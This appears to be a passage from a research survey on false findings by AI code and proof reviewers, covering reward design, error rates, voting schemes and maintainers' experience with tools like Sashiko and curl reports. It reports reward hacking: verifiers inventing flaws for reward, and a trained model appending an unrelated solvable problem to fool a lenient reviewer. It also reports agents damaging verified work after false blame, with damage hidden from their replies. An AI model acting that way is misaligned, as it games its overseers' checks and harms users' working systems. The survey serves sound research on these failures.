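With *b* = 1, the threshold is one third for a penalty of 0.5 and two thirds for a penalty of 2. In the example, 18 of the 30 flagged programs (60%) are flawed. This is between the two thresholds, so the best choice switches from flagging to silence when the penalty rises from 0.5 to 2. A reviewer that could tell its strong suspicions from its weak ones would still flag the strong ones under the heavier penalty.

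Many schemes also give a reward *a* for passing a clean program and a penalty *m* for missing a flaw. The threshold then becomes (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *m*). If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the threshold is one half.

A developer who wants to choose the threshold for reporting flaws after training can have the reviewer state a probability *q* that the program is flawed and reward it with 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a flawed program and 0 for a clean one. The average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, the probability that the program is flawed, so the reviewer doesn't increase its average reward by exaggerating its confidence.

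All these rewards are based on the verdict. They can train a reviewer to report no flaws in clean work, but they don't measure whether the flaws it names in flawed work are real.

### CriticGPT and its inserted bugs

OpenAI's 2024 model CriticGPT learned from people's rankings of whole critiques, as McAleese and colleagues describe. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug. They were instructed to favour accurate, thorough and concise critiques without nitpicks. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to score well on it.

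The inserted bug gave contractors something definite to look for, which made their rankings more consistent. When the team trained critics only on unaltered programs, the critics did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critique was better. Nobody had established that the unaltered programs were free of bugs, so this result is not evidence against training on items known to be clean. Contractors might have been unable to tell whether an obscure claim about an unaltered program was true.

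In tests on bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, CriticGPT caught more of them and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But it was more conservative than the production version of ChatGPT and sometimes less thorough.

To recover some thoroughness, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the critic to quote a passage from the program, which makes it comment on that passage, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation from each, and repeats this for four rounds. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, it picks the one with the highest value of

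reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, so a developer can adjust the balance between thoroughness and false or trivial claims without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

Human contractors could improve on that trade-off by editing CriticGPT's drafts. They often deleted some of its comments, and the resulting critiques had fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own but were about as thorough. Contractors working alone made the fewest false claims but wrote much less thorough critiques. They took about 50 minutes per program, so this kind of checking is too slow for training on millions of reviews.

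### A full reward for an invented flaw

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave this checking job to a second model. They were training a verifier, a model that reviews a mathematical proof by describing any problems and giving a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 means it has a fatal flaw. The proofs came from a model that attempted olympiad-style problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs.

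The first version of the reward was

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score), where *R*(score) = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Here *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the verifier's. The format term is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If both give a proof 0.5, the verifier earns the full reward, even if the problem it describes does not exist.

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, and judges whether the problems named in the analysis are real and justify the score. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses to provide its training data. Its ratings follow these rules:

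- 0 if every problem that the analysis names is unfounded
- 0.5 if some are real and some unfounded, or if the analysis has another fault, such as a score that does not match its findings
- 1 if every problem it names is real, or if it names none, and it has no other fault

The new reward multiplies this rating by the other two terms:

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta)

The following table applies both formulas to a proof that deserves 0.5, assuming that the format is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

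| What the verifier reports | Its score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real problem | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The real problem and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only an invented problem | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No problem | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the old reward, a verifier that suspected a flaw but couldn't find it earned more reward by inventing a problem than by reporting none. The new reward reverses this. Reporting no problems still loses the verifier half the reward, so it has an incentive to keep looking for the real flaw. That incentive comes only from the score term, because the meta-verifier accepts an empty list of problems even for a badly flawed proof.

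On proofs kept out of training, the meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's ratings had also served as the training reward, so some of the gain may come from analyses that fit what it rates highly without being better. Having mathematicians rate analyses from before and after training would settle how much.

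#### False alarms on correct proofs

The loophole exists only for flawed proofs. If the verifier invents a problem in a proof that deserves 1 and scores it 0.5, the old reward already falls to 0.5, and the new one falls to 0. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the verifier rejected correct proofs before and after the change. The accuracy of its scores stayed the same, which suggests that the change mainly improved the reasons it gave, not its verdicts.

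In tests of the finished system, the proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 verification attempts. This does not show that the false-alarm rate was low, because the search for a proof continued until one passed all 64 or the allowance ran out, and it may have discarded correct proofs.

#### Certifying correct proofs automatically

Meta-verification also let the team label new proofs with little human effort. The verifier wrote several independent analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked each analysis that reported a problem several times. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no problem in any analysis, the team labelled the proof correct. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians.

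This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks. However, if the verifier never noticed a flaw in a proof, the procedure would label the proof correct, and later training would then penalise any verifier that found the flaw.

### Adding correct proofs to the training data

A verifier can learn to give sound reasons and still reject too many correct proofs. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for university-level proofs and measured both kinds of error after each change to the training.

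Their verifier returns a list of errors, and an empty list counts as a verdict that the proof is correct. PhD-level mathematicians had marked the fatal and minor errors in each proof. A meta-verifier compares the verifier's list with theirs, an easier task than in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where the meta-verifier has no such marks to consult. It agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The reward has four levels:

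| Verifier's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Empty list for a correct proof, or all the relevant errors in a flawed one with no significant false findings | 1 |
| The main error, but with minor ones missing or a few false findings | 0.75 |
| A flawed proof rejected for mostly wrong reasons | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

This reward can still give partial credit for an invented error. Suppose the verifier assigns probability *p* to a proof being flawed but can't find the flaw. If it makes up an error, it receives 0.5 when the proof is flawed and nothing when it is correct, or 0.5*p* on average. If it returns an empty list, it receives 1 − *p* on average. Inventing an error therefore gives a higher average reward when *p* is above two thirds. Under the *DeepSeekMath-V2* reward, it would never score higher than an empty list. The verifier doesn't state its confidence under either reward, so neither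 trains calibration directly.

The table gives the error rates on 94 proofs that were not in the training data. The last four rows build on one another, starting from the reward just described.

| Stage | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| More expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 43.2% | 20.2% |
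| Repaired correct proofs added | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Eight reviews, all of which must accept | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for good reasons reduced the number of errors it missed but hardly changed its false-alarm rate. Adding more hard examples made false alarms more common, because the team had selected proofs that were likely to contain errors, which biased the verifier toward reporting errors.

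The large improvement came from adding about 1,200 correct proofs to the training data. To make them, Kong and colleagues gave flawed proofs back to the models that had written them, along with the experts' suggested corrections, and kept the repaired versions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both judged correct. The false-alarm rate fell by 24.6 percentage points, while the miss rate rose by 2.8. *J*, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, rose from 0.37 to 0.58, so the verifier had become better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones, as well as more lenient.

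This is the clearest evidence that training on clean items reduces false alarms, but it comes from one model and a test so small that different verdicts on a few proofs would change the rates by several points. The trained verifier's prompt also has a place for a reference solution, which someone reviewing new work wouldn't have.

#### How untrained models fare on the same kind of proof

On the full set of 888 proofs, most models without this training made the opposite mistake of accepting invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 3.6% of valid proofs but accepted 62.1% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort was stricter, rejecting 21.1% of valid proofs and accepting 26.7% of invalid ones.

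Kong and colleagues classified 95 false rejections by GPT-5.5 and attributed 94 of them to excessive strictness. The model treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Many of these objections probably described a real feature of the proof, such as a skipped step, and were wrong only about whether it mattered. The prompt's instruction to "judge conservatively" when a step lacks justification may have encouraged them.

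### Training labels without an answer key

Expert marks are expensive, so *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried to train reviewers without them. These reviewers judge each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, reviewed every solution 16 times without seeing the answer. A majority vote decided the label for each step. The team then used one review that matched the majority on every step as a training example.

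The trained reviewers were tested on *ProcessBench* and scored by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on flawed ones, so a reviewer that flags everything would score zero.

| Source of the training labels | Score |
|---|---|
| One review per solution | 63.9 |
| One review, then criticised and revised | 65.8 |
| One review, with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 |
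| Vote of 16 reviews on each step | 67.5 |

The reviews that had the correct answer trailed by only 1.1 points, but it is surprising that they did not win easily. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model that knows the answer tends to work backwards from it. It may mark sound steps as errors when a solution's final answer is wrong, and excuse flawed steps when the final answer is right. A reviewer trained on such labels learns to report errors in the sound parts of a failed solution.

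The team also labelled 788 steps by hand. The votes matched these labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single reviews. Voting helped more here than in Mahmud's tests of hardware reviewers, so the mistakes must have varied more from one review to the next. Any error that the reviewing model makes nearly every time would survive the vote, and the trained model would learn it.

The criticise-and-revise method in the second row resembles meta-verification, since the model checks its first review for wrongly flagged steps and missed mistakes. It helped less than voting, perhaps because the model was checking its own work. The combined score doesn't show how much of any improvement came from fewer false alarms.

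### Meta-verification data in a strict verifier

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of its models, the SFT checkpoint, learned by imitating 414,890 written examples instead of by earning rewards. Of these examples, 236,360 were reviews of proofs and 52,016 were meta-verifications, which judge whether a review is reliable. So that bad proofs would not dominate, the team kept every usable review that gave a score of 0.5 or 1 but only some of those that gave 0.

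The trained model was still a very strict verifier. The team compared three versions of the model on 300 proofs and accepted a proof only if all eight reviews gave it full marks. A jury of three models from other companies decided which proofs were correct.

| Verifier | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8% | 31.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on writing proofs | 64.2% | 12.4% |
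| After imitation, including meta-verification | 69.1% | 4.5% |

A single review by the SFT checkpoint could reject correct proofs much less often than these rates suggest. If the eight reviews were independent, a 14% chance of marking down a correct proof in each review would be enough to reject 70% of correct proofs. The choice of proofs also put the two trained versions at a disadvantage, because a panel of those two versions had already rejected 275 of the 300 during the search, and the team deliberately included many difficult ones.

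Moshkov and colleagues wanted a strict verifier. In their system, a wrongly accepted proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected one stays in the pool for further work. They did not train a version without the meta-verification examples, so their results can't show whether those examples reduced false findings. The results do show that including them and holding back some of the harshest reviews do not guarantee a low false-alarm rate.

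### Rewarding what a critique achieves

A developer without labelled findings can reward a critic for its effect on another model. The critic comments on an answer, the other model revises it, and the critic gets a reward if the revised answer is right. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that this made critics better at judging either right or wrong answers, but worse at judging the other kind. One such reward made the critic so conservative that it encouraged the other model to keep its answers, even wrong ones. Adding a bonus for corrected answers made the critic aggressive, and it led the other model to change right answers too.

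*ReCrit* (2026) rewards a critic based only on whether the answer is right before and after the criticism. The critic gets the largest reward when a wrong answer becomes right and the largest penalty when a right answer becomes wrong. It gets a small penalty when a wrong answer stays wrong and a small reward when a right answer stays right, which gives it some credit for not interfering. However, a false criticism is not penalized if the right answer stays right.

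Some critics report too few flaws and need training to report more. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that reviewed its own answers called only 4% of them wrong when 27% were. A penalty for false findings would have done little for this model because it so rarely reported a flaw. Rewarding accurate self-criticism raised the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right and wrong answers from 34.3% to 56.1%.

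*Sphinx* (2026) scores a written code review by how many items it covers on a checklist drawn from a reference review, and uses that score as a reward. A longer review is likely to cover more items, whether or not its other comments are true, so the reward also penalizes excessive length. This discourages padding, but it penalizes a short false comment no more than a short true one that isn't on the checklist.

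### Clean code beside its flawed twin

For security reviews, an obvious source of clean items is code in which someone has fixed a vulnerability. The flawed and fixed versions form a matched pair, and a reviewer must learn what distinguishes them.

*Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) reports that existing detectors often get such pairs backwards, giving the repaired version a higher probability of being vulnerable. This happens mainly because a repair usually adds code, and the detectors have learned to associate longer functions with vulnerabilities. The proposed training method penalises a detector when it rates the repaired version as more likely to be vulnerable than the original. During this training, both versions carry the same stated length, so the detector can't use length to separate them. When it later judges a single function, it averages its answers over several fixed values of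 the stated length.

*PatchCon* (2026) also trains on such pairs. It teaches the detector to represent a vulnerable function and its repaired version differently, and gives these pairs more weight than pairs of unrelated functions. Both methods produce classifiers that output a probability, but the same pairs could also train reviewers that write findings.

Repaired code is not enough on its own as a source of clean examples. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in writing about whether code is vulnerable, and at first used only repaired functions as clean examples. The model learned shortcuts, because the vulnerable and repaired versions often differed by a single added check. Some repairs had also failed to remove the vulnerability, so their "clean" labels were wrong. The model then made mistakes on ordinary harmless code. To address this, the paper added simple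 utility functions and well-tested components that had never had a known vulnerability.

They were copying the reasoning of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and also found that one was more prone to false alarms and the other to misses, so they mixed examples from both. They kept only examples that reached the right verdict, since a small model would otherwise learn false claims about security along with the style of reasoning.

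### Reviewers for people and reviewers for training

OpenAI trained its Codex code reviewer for people who will stop reading if too many comments are wrong. Trębacz and colleagues do not publish the reward, but they give the quantity that a reported finding should maximise:

*P*(correct) × *S* − *V* − *P*(incorrect) × *F*

Here *S* is the cost that a correct finding saves, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the harm done by a false alarm. Writing *p* for the probability that the finding is correct, it is worth reporting when

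*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does harm equal to losing another 20 minutes. A finding about a bug that would waste two hours is worth reporting if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. A finding that would save only 15 minutes needs at least an 86% chance. A finding that would save less than 10 minutes isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in someone's private notebook fits this last case.

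Access to the whole repository had already improved the reviewer, and this training improved it further. In use, it commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because nobody established which changes were free of flaws.

Trębacz and colleagues use a different reviewer to reward models they are training to write code. They argue that it is acceptable for this reviewer to be over-sensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training than avoiding false alarms. Rahman and colleagues found a good reason to be cautious about lenient reviewers. When they used theirs to reward a model for solving problems, the model learned to end its answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reviewer gave these answers full marks, and the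 model's real accuracy fell almost to zero until the team restricted the format.

False alarms also hurt training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model in which the strength of the training signal is proportional to *J*, so ten more points of false alarms weaken it as much as ten more points of misses. This kind of training compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so the signal depends on how much more often right answers earn a reward than wrong ones. Both kinds of error shrink that difference.

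That model assumes that a reviewer's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If the reviewer objects to a particular style, the model in training will learn to avoid that style, whether or not it causes errors. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model may learn to write overly cautious code to get its reviewer's approval.

Other developers tell a training-time verifier to give solutions the benefit of the doubt. The prompt in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) allows the verifier to reject a solution only if it finds a specific error that changes the final answer. If a suspected problem is ambiguous, the verifier must accept the solution "rather than hallucinating an error".

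### Whether the gains carry over to new kinds of work

CriticGPT provides some evidence that learning to find flaws carries over to other kinds of flaws. OpenAI trained it mostly on inserted bugs, but it also got better at finding natural ones. OpenAI then ran it on a large sample of ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

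The comparison shows that CriticGPT's reports pointed towards answers with real problems, but it is weaker evidence about how often the reports were false. In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem may have been false, or real but minor. The critique may also have persuaded some contractors to mark down answers that were fine.

There is less evidence on clean items, and it is less encouraging. Training on repaired functions alone did not teach *VulnLLM-R* to recognise ordinary harmless code, though this is weak evidence because some of the repaired functions were still vulnerable. Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor only on sycophancy, and it flagged most benign transcripts of other kinds. Kong and colleagues tested their verifier on new proofs, but the field and the kind of expert marks were the same as in training. Rahman and colleagues tested only mathematics.

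A reviewer may need to learn separately what acceptable work looks like in each field, because what an author can leave out varies by field. A proof may skip a routine calculation that a safety checklist must state in full. A team can check whether training has carried over by measuring the false-alarm rate of both the original and the trained reviewer on clean items from the new field. If the trained reviewer does worse, the team might first add a modest number of clean items from that field to the training data, since about 1,200 were enough to change the verifier that Kong and colleagues trained.

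## Deciding how strict a reviewer should be

A stricter reviewer misses fewer flaws but rejects more clean work. How strict it should be depends on how common flaws are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and what people or agents do with the findings.

### From error rates to the false share

Let π be the base rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate. A fraction 1 − π of the items is clean, and the reviewer rejects *f* of those. A fraction π is flawed, and the reviewer rejects 1 − *m* of those. If each rejection counts as one finding, and rejections of flawed items name the real flaw, then

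false share = *f*(1 − π) / [*f*(1 − π) + (1 − *m*)π]

After Farrag settled the disputed labels, the explain-and-fix prompt had a false-alarm rate of 5.9% and a miss rate of 0.8%, and the verdict-only prompt had rates of 3.7% and 1.0%. The formula gives these false shares:

| Programs that are buggy | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 6% |
| 30% | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 25% | 35% |
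| 1% | 79% | 85% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row. Its rejections look very reliable on a benchmark where half the programs are buggy. But in a project where 1% are buggy, the reviewer with the explain-and-fix prompt rejects about seven out of every hundred programs, and six of those seven have no bugs.

When 1% of programs are buggy, the reviewer's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.9% to about 0.1% to bring the share of its bug reports that are false down to 10%. Catching more bugs can't achieve this, because the reviewer already catches more than 99% of them.

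The false share also depends heavily on the labels. If 10% of programs are buggy, the explain-and-fix prompt's false share would be 59% with the audited labels as they stood before Farrag settled the disputes, compared with 35% afterward.

### What each prompt delivers per 100 submissions

Farrag also projected what a developer would receive from each prompt:

| Per 100 submissions | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
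|---|---|---|
| **If 10 are buggy** | | |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Explanations that locate the bug | none | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 9.2 |
| **If 30 are buggy** | | |
| Correct programs rejected | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Buggy programs rejected | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Explanations that locate the bug | none | 29.6 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | none | 27.7 |

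When 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the longer prompt leads to two more false rejections but also produces about ten diagnoses and nine working fixes. The increase in false rejections is 3.4 if programs that fail only at a numeric limit count as correct, and 4.9 with the audited labels.

If software only reads the verdict, the longer prompt has almost no benefit. If a developer has to repair the program, a diagnosis could save more time than the extra false alarms waste, but Farrag did not time any developers. A team could also ask for a verdict first, and for a diagnosis only after a rejection. That should keep the lower false-alarm rate, although nobody has tested it on these programs.

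### Reviewing the same work several times

A team can also change how strict a reviewer is by running it several times and choosing how many rejections it takes to reject an item. Suppose each of five reviews has a 5.9% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent. If any one of them can reject, the chance of rejecting a clean item is

1 − (1 − 0.059)^5 ≈ 26%

If at least three of the five must reject, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.2%. Majority voting would then nearly eliminate false alarms, though it would require a few extra model calls.

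Repeated reviews of the same item are far from independent. When Farrag's reviewers rejected a program labelled correct and then judged it again, they rejected it again about five times in six. If the errors were independent, the second rejection rate would have been about the same as the overall rate for first reviews, which was 10% to 16% depending on the prompt. Some of those programs were defective despite the label, so some of the repeated rejections were justified. Across 3,341 requests of all kinds that happened to be answered twice, the verdict changed in only 2.6%.

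As an invented example, suppose a reviewer always rejects 5% of clean programs because it misreads something in them, and rejects each of the others with a probability of just under 1%. A single review still has a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. The table compares this reviewer with one whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Independent errors | Mostly repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 5.9% | 5.9% |
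| Any of five can reject | 26% | 9.4% |
| Three of five must reject | 0.2% | 5.0% |

When the same errors recur across reviews, rejecting work if any one review rejects it does less harm than the formula predicts, and voting helps much less than predicted. This fits Mahmud's hardware reviews, where voting among five answers from the same model did not improve accuracy.

#### Pessimistic verification

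Rejecting a mathematical proof if any one of several reviews reports an error can be a good choice. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pessimistic verification and test three forms of it in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. The simplest repeats the same review of the whole proof. Another splits the proof into short pieces and has the model examine each one closely. The progressive form checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once a check reports an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks.

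On 300 olympiad-level proofs, the progressive form raised GPT-5-mini's false-alarm rate from 7.7% to 14.3%. Its miss rate fell from about 32% to 16%, so *J*, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. Majority voting had almost no effect.

Huang and colleagues explain that a subtle error in a proof is easy to overlook, so perhaps only one of several reviews will catch it. A majority vote would discard that one correct objection. Farrag's reviewers almost never missed a bug in a short program, so adding more reviews that could each reject the program would have caught hardly any more bugs.

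They also read some of the rejections that the benchmark counted as false and sorted them by what the reviewer had objected to:

| Reviewer | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, at least 45% of these "false" rejections were based on a critical error that the human graders missed. For the small Qwen model, nearly all were baseless. A pessimistic rule therefore suits a strong reviewer much better than a weak one. The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues looked only at rejected proofs, so they would not have found errors that both the graders and the reviewer missed.

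The rule also suits work that is easy to revise. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 points without any checking. When it revised its proofs after each rejection, it scored 17 with twelve repeated reviews and 22 with the progressive form. In these experiments, a false rejection usually led only to another round of work, but Huang and colleagues saw the model change some correct solutions into wrong ones.

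### Fixing what was not broken

A false finding does more harm when someone acts on it. Farrag's reviewers proposed fixes for programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of those fixes failed the tests or did not run. The share was 28.9% for programs with no confirmed defect. Most of the fixes that did not run had changed a function's name or return type.

The 28.9% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 44%, because it comes from fixes to only 57 programs. Weak tests probably miss some of the damage. Among all the programs labelled correct, the rate was 28.0% on HumanEval, which has thorough tests, and 11.8% on MBPP, where some programs have just three tests.

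If 10 of 100 submissions are buggy and a team applies every fix untested, these rates imply that the team would repair about nine programs and break one or two that worked.

#### Agents that accept false blame

Coding agents now act on criticism without a person in between. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often agents damage correct work after someone wrongly blames it for a problem.

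The benchmark has 365 tasks. In each one, the agent either inherits correct work with a record of why it is correct, or does the work itself and verifies it. It then receives an accusation, for example from a colleague or in a project file, without being told what to change. The facts that would disprove the accusation are somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a provider's private dashboard, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

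In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault. The approved setting is correct, and no replacement certificate exists. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even after identifying that this would turn off secure connections to the site.

To measure damage, Mao and colleagues replayed a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to that website, and counted a run as damaging if any of them failed. A language model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, and its labels matched those of experts in 85% of the runs they checked. These are the results for seven of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code:

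| Model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The strongest models damaged work more often than they accepted blame. Claude Opus 5 had first cited the evidence that the work was correct in 59% of the runs where it did damage, whereas Qwen had accepted the blame in 95% of its damaging runs. A developer who reads only an agent's replies could therefore miss much of the damage that stronger models do.

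Agents also damaged work that they had just finished and checked, on average only about one point less on a 100-point scale than work they had inherited. Accusations in project files were especially effective. Agents accepted the claim and made a destructive change in 39.7% of those runs. It may therefore be risky for a reviewer to save unconfirmed findings in files that other agents read as instructions.

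Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, using four different agent programs:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| An instruction not to undo verified work without new evidence that the agent can check | 13.2% |
| A block on destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms | 11.9% |
| The same block, but only when the transcript shows signs of false blame or ignored evidence | 10.8% |

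A single written instruction produced most of the reduction. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score. The benchmark would need a matching set of true accusations to measure how often these safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

The damage rates are also probably higher than after an ordinary code review, because an agent can often test a reviewer's claim by running the program. Alarms about permissions, remote systems or other people's intentions are closer to the cases that Mao and colleagues studied.

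### What false findings cost maintainers

People have to spend time on a false finding even when they reject it. Farrag cites an open-source study by Lin and colleagues (2026) in which developers rejected most comments from reviewing agents. A rejected comment may be true but trivial, so the rejection rate is not the rate of false findings.

The dispute over Sashiko, the Linux kernel reviewer, shows that people can count the same results very differently. In March 2026, Andrew Morton searched for emails in which he had passed Sashiko's reviews on to authors. In 22 cases, the authors had replied that changes were needed, and in 2 that none were. One reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet.

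Of the 24 clear replies, 22 (92%) confirmed a problem. Lorenzo Stoakes included the unanswered emails and got 22 out of 35, or about 63%, for whole reviews. He estimated from experience, without counting, that about half of the individual comments were valid.

They also disagreed about what a 50% rate would justify. Morton thought it was "plenty high enough" for people to check the output, and was willing to merge less code if it had fewer bugs. He proposed not accepting a set of changes until its developers had resolved or refuted every problem Sashiko reported.

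Stoakes objected that this would add to the work of already overloaded maintainers. A newcomer might repeatedly rewrite a patch to satisfy invented complaints, and a maintainer would have to step in. Each run of the reviewer could produce new complaints. Some were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they were relevant. He also pointed out that a model can generate more comments than people have time to check.

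Stoakes suggested that maintainers use Sashiko as an aid and consider only its critical and high-severity findings, provided these don't take too long to check. Roman Gushchin, one of Sashiko's developers, agreed that nobody should have to answer every comment but thought it reasonable to require answers to the serious ones. He also asked whether people would reject a system that found every bug if 20% of its reports were false. Stoakes replied that the current system was nowhere near that.

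In July 2026, Stoakes still went through the tool's comments on his own changes and prepared a new version that addressed the valid ones. Many of the others were variants of one mistake, a claim that a value would be wrong before it had been set, although his code set it in time. Merging such duplicates would have saved him work without hiding any real bug. After their private trial, the ext4 developers chose to have the tool's reviews sent to their public mailing list.

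#### Mistaken comments about confusing code

Some developers argue that a false finding can still be useful, but pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?* on the Linux news site LWN, called false positives from a tool "pure loss". A human reviewer who makes a mistake at least learns from the correction. Too many false reports also lead people to ignore the real ones.

pbonzini (2026) replied in the same discussion that a false report can suggest that the code needs a comment. In one of his examples, Sashiko had described a problem that could not occur in the current code but might after a later change. On another set of changes, the tool had found six things worth changing, including small bugs and places where better comments would help human readers. Another kernel developer, Kairui Song, judged all of Sashiko's usable findings on his changes to be false but said that he might add a few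 more comments to the code.

Even with this benefit, someone still has to work out what a false report means and why it is wrong, as pm215 answered. But the benefit is a reason for a team checking a sample of findings to record "false, but the code was unclear" separately from "false".

A persuasive false finding can also make code worse. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, warned that a reviewer could catch half of all bugs and still do harm if developers introduced more bugs while responding to its mistakes. Another user replied that Sashiko's confident comments were rarely wrong, and that its tentative ones often pointed to code that was hard to read. Neither user offered data. The broken fixes in Farrag's study show that this harm can occur, but models made those edits, and a developer who knows the code might reject many of them.

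#### Security reports to curl

The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. During 2025, strangers sent in more and more reports that a model had written and nobody had checked, and the maintainers had to deal with the invented findings in them.

According to LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He tried banning them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better but not well enough, and the project ended the rewards at the start of 2026.

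By April, the problem had largely gone. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all of them involved AI. He described most of them as very good. He confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, about the same as before AI reports became common. Both the rewards and the models had changed, so it is unclear which made more difference.

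Although only 15% of the reports were confirmed, many of the other 85% described real bugs that posed no security risk. In one week of April, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, confirmed one report out of seven and noted that the underlying problem in several recent reports was unclear documentation.

The clearest breakdown comes from November 2026, when Anthropic scanned curl's code at the project's request and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

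| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of these findings, 9% were false if they are read as claims that curl has a bug, and 89% if they are read as claims that it has a vulnerability, so a reader needs to know which claim the reviewer was making. The project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which raises the 89% figure.

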